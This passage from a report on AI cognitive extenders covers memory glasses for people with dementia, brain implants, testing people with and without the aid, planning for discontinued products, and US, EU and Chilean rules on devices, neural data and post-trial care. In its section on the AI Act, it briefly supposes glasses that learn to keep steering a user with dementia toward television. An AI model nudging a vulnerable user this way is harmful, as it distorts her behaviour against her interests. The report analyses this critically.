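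The system seems a reasonable compromise when practising alone is dangerous, but the sessions were short and the students were healthy. The rule could harm someone with dementia, because a large gap between her aided and unaided performance may mean that she can no longer learn the task. The software would then withdraw help where she needed it most. A version for her would have to reduce help only when there was evidence that she was improving.

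### Showing doubt in a useful form

Gutoreva and colleagues want AI systems to signal uncertainty, but a signal is useful only if the person can act on it. Helen can act more easily on "I'm not sure who this is. Ask her name" than on "Anna, 73%".

The glasses also need a rule for when to show a name. Suppose a wrong name does nine times as much harm as a right name does good. If p is the probability that the name is right, showing it is worthwhile when p > 9(1 − p), which means p is above 90%. This works only if the software's confidence is accurate, so the maker should check that about nine in ten of the names the software rates at 90% are right.

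*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a set of design proposals for augmented and virtual reality, suggests marking which information a person has confirmed and which the AI has inferred. Helen's glasses could use one colour for names that her daughter entered and another for the software's guesses. *Self++* also suggests letting people undo the system's actions and see anything it has hidden.

Too many warnings would be distracting. In one framework that Piumsomboon describes, the AI gives explanations automatically only in certain cases, such as when it is unsure, and otherwise waits for the user to ask. That seems sensible for Helen, though she may not remember that she can ask.

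### Failures and updates

Technical faults can cancel out an extender's benefits. *Technologies to Support Community-Dwelling Persons With Dementia* mentions a prompting device that had no effect on quality of life, possibly because of the many technical problems during the study. An extender should therefore run its most important functions on the device itself. If Helen's glasses lose their connection, they should still recognise her family and warn her about the hob.

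A simpler fallback mode can cover other failures. When the battery is low, the glasses might switch off everything except hazard warnings and a button to call Helen's daughter. They should clearly announce this, because Helen may otherwise assume that no warning means the hob is off. Some protection should not depend on the glasses. For example, a hob that switches itself off will work even if she has left them in the bedroom.

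A maker can send an urgent security update straight away if it changes nothing that Helen sees or hears. Updates that change labels, prompts or the voice should wait until she or her daughter has approved them. Before either of them approves an update, Helen should try the new version on a few familiar tasks to see how she gets on with it. She and her daughter should also be able to go back to the old version.

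### Testing with the aid, without it and after a change

Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend certifying extenders for normal operation with a range of users, but "most especially when the cognitive extender changes or ceases to operate". This is good advice because the usual test, with everything working, misses the situations in which an extender can leave people worse off. They do not set out a procedure, but their advice implies at least these tests:

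- with the extender working normally
- without it, both after a warning and after a sudden stop
- in its fallback mode
- after each update that changes what the user sees or hears

They also say that people should be able to stop using an extender without becoming disabled. Taken literally, this would rule out T15's speech implant, because he could not speak clearly without it, whatever its design. It would be fairer to require that losing an extender not leave someone worse off than if they had never had it, and that they have another way to call for help.

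Users should be tested without the extender more than once. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that AI help can improve performance at first but later leave it worse than if the person had never used AI. Small differences in initial skill or reliance can also lead to very different results. A good score after one month is therefore weak evidence of how someone will perform in the second year.

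### An on-off-on trial in one person

A family can get good evidence of whether an extender helps someone by testing her with it on, then off, then on again. If her score falls when the extender is turned off and recovers when it is turned back on, the extender probably made the difference, because learning or decline alone would usually move her score in one direction.

This design can also correct for a steady decline. Suppose Helen would score 80 with the glasses and 50 without, but her illness lowers her score by two points between tests. She scores 80 with the glasses, then 48 without them, then 76 with them again. Her average with the glasses is 78, and subtracting 48 gives the correct difference of 30. Comparing only the first two scores would give 32.

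The correction fails if she declines suddenly, perhaps because of an infection. What she learns from the glasses may also carry over into the period without them, as it seems to have done in the Sussex test. Repeating the cycle would help, but in a progressive illness her condition may have changed by the time the repeat ends.

An on-off-on trial cannot measure atrophy either, because it has no comparison group. *Extradural Motor Cortex Stimulation might improve episodic and working memory* shows how comparing on with off can mislead. It reports tests of two people with Parkinson's disease before they had a brain stimulator implanted, and afterwards with it off and with it on. On delayed recall of a word list, one patient scored 10.3 out of 15 before surgery, 5.6 with the stimulator off and 11.9 with it on. The score with stimulation was more than double the score without it, but only 1.6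 points higher than before surgery. The fall to 5.6 might have come from the disease, from switching the device off or from chance. The other patient scored 8.7, 8.7 and 9.9.

### Planned periods without the aid

Vold and Hernández-Orallo think that planned, temporary removal can help people understand what an extender does for them, much as people notice how bad their hearing is when they take out their hearing aids. It also lets the user's family discover problems while someone is there to help. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, the remedy for a skill that has faded from disuse is, in principle, to restore the practice that AI displaced.

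An occasional day without the extender can test a skill, but it is probably too little practice to maintain one. It can also be frightening. Helen may forget why the labels have gone, and she may not remember the lesson the next day. Switching off a brain stimulator can bring symptoms back, so only a clinician should arrange it. T15 would lose his voice for a day, even though everyone already knows he depends on the extender to speak.

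A planned period without the extender makes sense only if the result could change what someone does next. Removing help from one task is often enough. Helen could make breakfast without labels while her daughter sits in the kitchen and the hazard warnings stay on. Helen should agree to this beforehand, and her daughter should turn the labels back on if Helen becomes upset, whatever she agreed to earlier.

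### What clinicians should do

Vold and Hernández-Orallo give clinicians six duties, which they adapt from Bauer, Glenn and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical perspectives on recommending digital technology for patients with mental illness*:

1. Decide when to recommend an extender.
2. Find out what other extenders the patient uses, and how they might interact.
3. Understand how the extender monitors the patient.
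4. Explain its effects to the patient.
5. Keep up with new developments.
6. Scrutinise and validate extenders.

The second duty is easy to overlook, but if Helen's glasses and phone both remind her to take the same tablet, she might take it twice. On the fourth duty, Bauer and colleagues worry that recommending constant monitoring could weaken the message that patients can learn to cope with their symptoms. A clinician who recommends glasses should therefore encourage the patient to keep using notes and routines that already work.

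The sixth duty is too much for one doctor. Bauer and colleagues want an independent organisation to certify apps that affect treatment, and to keep doing so as the technology changes. They point out that two phones of the same model, bought on the same day, can contain different sensors. Even official approval may be little assurance that an app is safe or useful. They cite studies of apps accredited by a British health library, which found inadequate security in 89% of the 79 apps tested and unproved clinical value in over 85% of those for mental health. Although doctors cannot check the sensors themselves, they can still check whether the extender helps a particular patient.

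### A worked example

Suppose Ruth, who is 74 and has early dementia, lives with her husband, David, and wants glasses that label objects and people at home. The following plan is an illustration with invented scores.

Ruth and her occupational therapist choose four tasks that she cares about and sometimes gets wrong: making coffee, finding five things in the kitchen, naming five regular visitors from photographs and phoning her son. Each task has five steps or items, and she gets a point for each one she manages without help from another person. They leave out medicines and cooking, which are too dangerous to test this way. David also notes how often he steps in, whether she follows a wrong label and whether she seems upset.

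She does the tasks on two days before getting the glasses. After three months of using the glasses, she does the tasks every day for a week while wearing them. The next day she does them with the labels off, with David and the therapist present. She then does them for two more days with the labels on. The therapist records the tasks on video so that someone who does not know which day it was can score them.

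| Task (out of 5) | Before the glasses | Week with labels | Day without labels | Labels on again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making coffee | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding things | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Naming visitors | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Phoning her son | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Total (out of 20) | 12 | 17 | 9 | 17 |

Ruth, David and the therapist agreed on thresholds before the test:

- If Ruth becomes distressed or does something dangerous, the test stops at once.
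- If her total without labels is at least three points lower than before she had the glasses, they repeat the day within two weeks. If the result is similar, they strengthen her other supports.
- If her total without labels is below 10, someone must be able to reach her the same day whenever the glasses fail and David is out.

Her total of 9 is down from 17 with the labels and 12 before she had the glasses. If she scores 9 again on the repeat, her illness might explain the fall from 12, or she might have lost the habit of looking for things, or David might have stopped putting things back in the same place. They can act without knowing which, because fixed places and paper labels should help in each case.

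The scores for each task are more useful than the total. Ruth needs little help with coffee, so the therapist can start fading those prompts. The glasses help her name visitors, and she does no worse without them than she did at first. They don't help her phone her son, so a phone with his picture on a large button might work better.

After an update that changes the labels or prompts, she repeats the tasks for three days. If her total falls by two points or more, or she follows a wrong label into danger, David goes back to the old version and tells the maker. They repeat the day without labels every six months, unless it has become too distressing.

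They also plan for the product being discontinued. Before buying the glasses, David asks how much notice the maker will give, whether the glasses will work without its servers, and whether he can export the names and photographs. He prints a copy every few months and keeps the paper labels up. If the maker gives three months' notice, he and the therapist look for a replacement and test it while the old glasses still work. If there isn't one, they turn off the glasses' labels one room at a time, starting with the room where Ruth needs them least, and arrange more visits before turning them off in the kitchen. If the glasses stop working without notice, their son stays for the first few days.

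Ruth may need to stop using the glasses while the company is still supporting them. If she keeps taking them off, or if two tests in a row show that she does no better with them than without, David should put them away and arrange for someone to help her instead.

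## What do laws and official rules require?

The legal duties the maker of Ruth's glasses owes her depend mainly on whether the glasses are a medical device or a consumer product. In both the United States and the European Union, that classification depends largely on what the maker says the glasses are for, so two pairs with the same cameras and software can come under different rules.

### The same glasses under different rules

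The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains which products the US regulator does not intend to regulate. A product qualifies if its maker promotes it only for general wellness and it poses little risk. The maker may claim, for example, that it improves concentration, problem-solving or the capacity to learn, but not that it restores a function impaired by disease. Products that pierce the skin or go inside the body never qualify.

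The EU's Medical Device Regulation draws a similar line. It covers products that their makers intend for treating or alleviating a disease, or for compensating for an injury or disability. An extender sold to compensate is therefore probably a medical device, while one sold to augment is probably not. For memory glasses, the likely results are:

| What the maker claims | United States | European Union |
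|---|---|---|
| "Never forget a name at a party" | Consumer product | Consumer product |
| "Sharpens your concentration" | Wellness product | Consumer product |
| "Helps people with Alzheimer's recognise their family" | Medical device | Medical device |
| "Slows memory loss in dementia" | Medical device | Medical device |

A maker could try to avoid the device rules by advertising to "anyone who forgets names" while expecting most buyers to have dementia. The FDA looks at a product's interface and functions as well as its advertising, so a setting called "dementia mode" would reveal that the maker intended the product for people with dementia. But if Helen's daughter buys ordinary AI glasses for her mother, they remain a consumer product, even if Helen relies on them all day.

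Brain stimulation is an exception, because both the US and the EU regulate it even when the maker claims only to improve a healthy brain. The FDA cites a stimulator marketed as improving memory as an example of a product too risky for its wellness policy. The EU device rules cover equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull, even if it has no medical purpose.

### What each side requires

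The maker of a medical device in the US normally has to register it, follow rules on labelling and manufacturing quality, and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Many devices also need FDA review before they go on sale. The FDA does not intend to enforce any of these duties for low-risk wellness products, but it warns that this policy does not mean the products are safe or effective. General consumer law still applies to these products, including bans on deceptive advertising and duties to report dangerous products.

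In the EU, makers of all but the lowest-risk devices generally need a certificate from an independent assessor (a "notified body"). They must also monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents. Consumer glasses have to meet general safety rules, but nobody has to test whether they help people remember things.

In the US, a change to a medical device already on sale normally needs another review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software that its maker improves every few months. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) therefore describes how makers can get changes approved in advance. The maker sets out what it plans to change, how it will develop and test each change, and what effects it expects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new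 application for each one, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains.

This is a sensible compromise, but its value depends on what the maker tests. A plan that measured only the software's accuracy would allow an update like the translator's, which made fewer errors but caused its regular user to miss more of them. A plan for Helen's glasses should require tests with people who already rely on the old version.

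### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act also requires makers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight, and make the systems accurate and secure. An AI medical device is high-risk if the device rules require an independent assessor to check it.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. For uses that the Act lists separately, such as emotion recognition, they begin on 2 December 2027. Products already on sale when the duties begin are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design. Someone who buys medical memory glasses in July 2028 may therefore never get the Act's full protection, and makers will have a reason to keep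 later changes small.

Most consumer extenders will avoid the high-risk duties. The amended Act excludes AI used only for convenience or "user assistance" from its definition of a safety component, unless a failure would endanger someone's health or safety. Extenders that recognize faces may still face these duties, because the Act's separate list of high-risk systems includes those that identify people at a distance without their active involvement. This could include glasses that name a visitor at the door.

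During the negotiations, members of the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where few of its duties apply directly. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that the devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that gave it meaning. The industry group MedTech Europe reports that EU governments prevailed and that both the Act and medical device law will apply. However, the final law allows the European Commission to remove duties that device law already covers equally well.

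On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, for its version of a reform of the medical device rules. According to the Romanian news site Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee wants the Commission to write AI rules tailored to medical devices, and it wants to exempt some updates from a full new assessment. The whole Parliament is due to vote in mid-December, and negotiations with EU governments would follow.

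The Commission's original proposal for this reform would also put some software and active implants in lower risk classes, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). If a memory aid fell into the lowest class as a result and no longer needed an independent assessor, it would usually stop being high-risk under the AI Act too.

### The ban on exploiting vulnerability

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban covers both consumer products and medical devices. It applies only if the system's objective or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

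The maker need not have intended the distortion. In the case where Helen's glasses learned to keep suggesting television, she is vulnerable because of her illness, and the prompts have changed what she does. The dispute would be over whether a winter indoors is a significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists factors the Commission uses to judge significant harm under a neighbouring ban on manipulation, including severity, cumulative effects, the person's vulnerability and reversibility. On those factors, Helen would have a reasonable case if she had lost the strength to walk outside, and a weak one if she had only watched more television than she would have liked.

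The Commission also allows "lawful persuasion". According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a system is likely to qualify if it works transparently, supports free and informed consent, and follows the relevant laws. Consent is a poor safeguard for someone with dementia, who may agree to a setting and forget it within hours.

The ban also leaves out people who are vulnerable only because they depend on the extender. A healthy 40-year-old who can no longer work without a chatbot does not qualify for protection on grounds of age or disability. The separate ban on manipulative techniques might protect him. The law firm Wiggin quotes one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot that exploits individual vulnerabilities to get people to "adopt unhealthy habits or engage in dangerous activities".

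### Getting an implant approved and paid for

Implants always need regulatory review, so countries differ mainly in how quickly they review them and who pays afterwards. China approved NEO, the implant that works a robotic glove, through a special procedure for innovative devices. Dhawan explains that an applicant needs a Chinese patent on the core mechanism and must show that the device's main working principle is new in China. In 2024, approvals by this route took an average of 180 days, about half the usual time.

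NEO, a brain-computer interface, had a billing code within 48 hours of its approval. The health insurance agency could act so quickly because it had created payment categories for these devices a year earlier, before there were any products to bill under them.

The US has no special route for brain-computer interfaces. A maker can apply for the FDA's Breakthrough Devices programme, which offers priority review and more frequent meetings with FDA staff but does not lower the standard of evidence. CorTec's stroke implant joined the programme in April 2026. According to Dhawan, the comparable US route takes an average of just over 300 days at best. FDA approval does not determine whether insurers will pay. Soon after NEO's approval, the FDA and the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, announced a pathway called RAPID to bring approval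 and payment decisions closer together.

China's preparation is worth copying, because a patient gains little from an approved implant that no hospital can afford. But a billing code for a new implant does not ensure that anyone will pay to repair it in ten years. When payment agencies create a category for the first operation, they could also create categories for maintenance, replacement and removal.

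### Who controls the brain data

Device approval in either country does not regulate what a company may do with recordings from someone's brain. Dhawan notes that one signature before surgery typically covers treatment, research and any commercial use, including training AI. He recommends asking patients for separate consent to each use and letting them change their minds later, since an implant may record for years.

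Chile was the first country to protect brain data in its constitution. A 2021 amendment requires the law to protect brain activity and the information from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a brain-recording headset from the US company Emotiv. He could not export his recordings without a paid licence, and the company kept them in its cloud. In 2023, the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data. It held that the company needed specific consent to use such data for research, and rejected Emotiv's defence that the data were anonymous.

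Deleting the data suited Girardi, who did not need the headset, but it would suit T15 much less because his speech decoder learned from his recordings. People who depend on an extender also need a right to a usable copy of their data, so that they can take it to another device.

In the US, states have acted first to regulate neural data. Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* counted ten states that had drafted bills by March 2026, four of which had passed. California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana have acted. Mondaq's *Neural Data Is The Next Frontier In Biometric Privacy* describes a pending Illinois bill that would let people sue. California is also considering rules for neurotechnology at work, and Johnson (2026) reports in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* that companies and unions are trying to shape them.

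The definitions leave large gaps. Colorado protects biological data, including neural data, only if a company uses it or intends to use it to identify someone, so a company that used brain signals only to move a cursor could argue that it was not covered. The Illinois bill excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so it would not cover glasses that infer from a wearer's eye movements that she is confused. Most of these laws protect neural data by adding it to an existing list of sensitive data. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, the privacy scholar Solove (2026) argues that protecting neural data is not enough. His criticism applies especially to extenders, because a log of everything Helen asked her glasses could reveal more about her mind than a recording of her brainwaves.

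No comprehensive federal privacy law fills these gaps. Antonopoulos points out in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, and that its rule on reporting breaches of health data probably applies too. The MIND Act, a bill three senators introduced in September 2025, would have the FTC study the subject and recommend a framework.

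The broadest set of principles comes from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, whose 194 member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. Unlike the Illinois bill, it covers eye tracking, heart rate and other data that can reveal a mental state. It calls for such data to be collected only with explicit consent or another legal basis, and for use at work to be strictly voluntary. It also urges governments to ban the manipulative use of neural data in recommender systems, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*. But the recommendation is non-binding guidance on which governments can base their own policies (UN News, 2025).

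### Lost skill, bad updates and the end of support

Most of these rules cover whether a product is safe while it works or who may see its data. They do much less about three harms that matter especially for extenders.

| Rule | Loss of unaided skill | Harmful update | End of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA wellness policy | No duty | No FDA review | No duty |
| FDA device rules | No general requirement to test for it | Review, or a plan approved in advance | No general duty to continue |
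| EU device rules | No general requirement to test for it | Review of significant changes | Notice in some cases |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Overseers must be able to guard against over-reliance | New assessment after a substantial change | No duty to continue |
| UNESCO recommendation | Mentions "de-skilling" in education | Calls for cybersecurity standards | Calls for durable technology |
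| Neural data laws | No | No | Some let users obtain their data |

Laws and official rules give the least attention to loss of skill. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to let their overseers stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. That might help a doctor question a diagnostic program today, but the rule does not require anyone to check how well she reads scans without it. UNESCO is more direct and wants oversight of neurotechnology in education to address "dependency or de-skilling". This would cover a pupil using a headset that trains attention, but not the Turkish pupils, because their chatbot is not neurotechnology.

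The law covers updates better, and a new EU directive will soon strengthen injured users' claims. For products sold after 9 December 2026, makers can be liable for injury caused by a faulty software update or by failing to supply an update needed for safety. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury, but a user who had simply become worse at remembering names would probably have no claim.

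EU law will set a minimum period of security support for consumer glasses but not for medical ones. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products to fix security weaknesses for at least five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life. It exempts products covered by the medical device rules, which have their own security requirements but no such minimum period. The Act requires only security fixes, so the maker of consumer glasses could still close the servers that recognise Helen's visitors.

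EU device makers must give notice, normally six months ahead, if they expect to stop supplying a device and this could cause serious harm. They must tell the authorities and the distributors, hospitals and health professionals they supply directly, so patients may only hear second-hand. The rule also concerns the supply of devices, while someone who already has an implant needs repairs and software. The Commission has proposed a list of "critical devices" whose makers might have to share information about supply risks, which could give hospitals an earlier warning.

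### What researchers owe after a trial

US rules require researchers to tell participants about the risks of a trial, but require little of researchers after it ends. In studies with more than minimal risk, researchers must explain whether compensation and treatment are available for injuries. Where relevant, they must also explain what happens if a participant leaves early. They do not have to promise repairs, batteries or continued use of an implant.

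EU rules require more planning. The plan for a device trial must describe how researchers will follow up with participants afterwards and provide any extra care they need because they took part. For implants, researchers must at least be able to trace the devices, but these rules don't guarantee that a participant can get a new transmitter eight years later.

The Declaration of Helsinki is the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics. Its 2024 version requires sponsors and researchers to arrange, before a trial starts, for participants to keep getting a treatment that they still need and that the trial has found beneficial and reasonably safe. The researchers, a health system or a government can provide it, and an ethics committee can approve exceptions. But the Declaration is not a law, so a participant usually can't go to court over a breach of it alone.

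Chile's 2015 Ricarte Soto Law gives participants in trials of drugs and medical devices the right to continue the treatment free of charge for as long as it helps them, and the company or institution authorised to run the trial must pay for it. In the US and the EU, no one has a general duty to pay for an implant's upkeep after the trial funding ends, unless a contract, a consent form or an insurer provides for it. For this reason, *OUR BCI*, written by people with implants, calls for each research team to name a payer in advance.

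### Would stronger duties keep useful devices from patients?

Trial participants accept brain surgery partly to benefit future patients, and the company may later profit from what it learned from them. It seems unfair for participants alone to bear the consequences if the company loses interest. Without binding rules that give every team the same duty, careful teams are also at a disadvantage, because a team that promises lifelong support will look more expensive to its funders than one that promises nothing.

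Critics of these duties reply that each one costs money and takes time, and that delay harms patients too. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) links the current EU device rules to delays in patients' access to devices. MedTech Europe's industry paper *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps find cancer in tissue samples. It argues that the software's makers already have to prove that it works and monitor it after sale, so a separate AI assessment would repeat those checks without making patients safer.

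MedTech Europe has a good point where two laws require the same test, but it doesn't apply to tests that neither law requires, such as measuring how well doctors find cancer without the software after using it for a year. The worry about delay is more serious for implants. If the university that ran T15's trial had needed to guarantee maintenance for life, it might never have run the trial, and a person with ALS may not live long enough to join a better-funded one.

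But some of the missing duties would have only modest costs. A maker can give patients a year's notice, let them export their data and give technical documents to whoever takes on repairs. Researchers can add a test without the extender to a trial they are already running. Regulators could require these things now with little risk of driving useful devices away.

Long-term maintenance and removal cost far more, and a legal duty to pay for them is worth little if the company is bankrupt. Setting money aside in advance would solve that problem, but a small company might not be able to spare it. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten years of support for one trial's participants would cost $2 million, and one company in five fails and leaves that bill unpaid. If each company held its own reserve, it would have to set aside the full $2 million. A shared insurance fund would need about $400,000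 from each, plus running costs. A real fund would have to charge riskier companies more so that careful ones did not pay for reckless ones. For university trials with no product to sell, the public funder could pay the premium as part of the grant.
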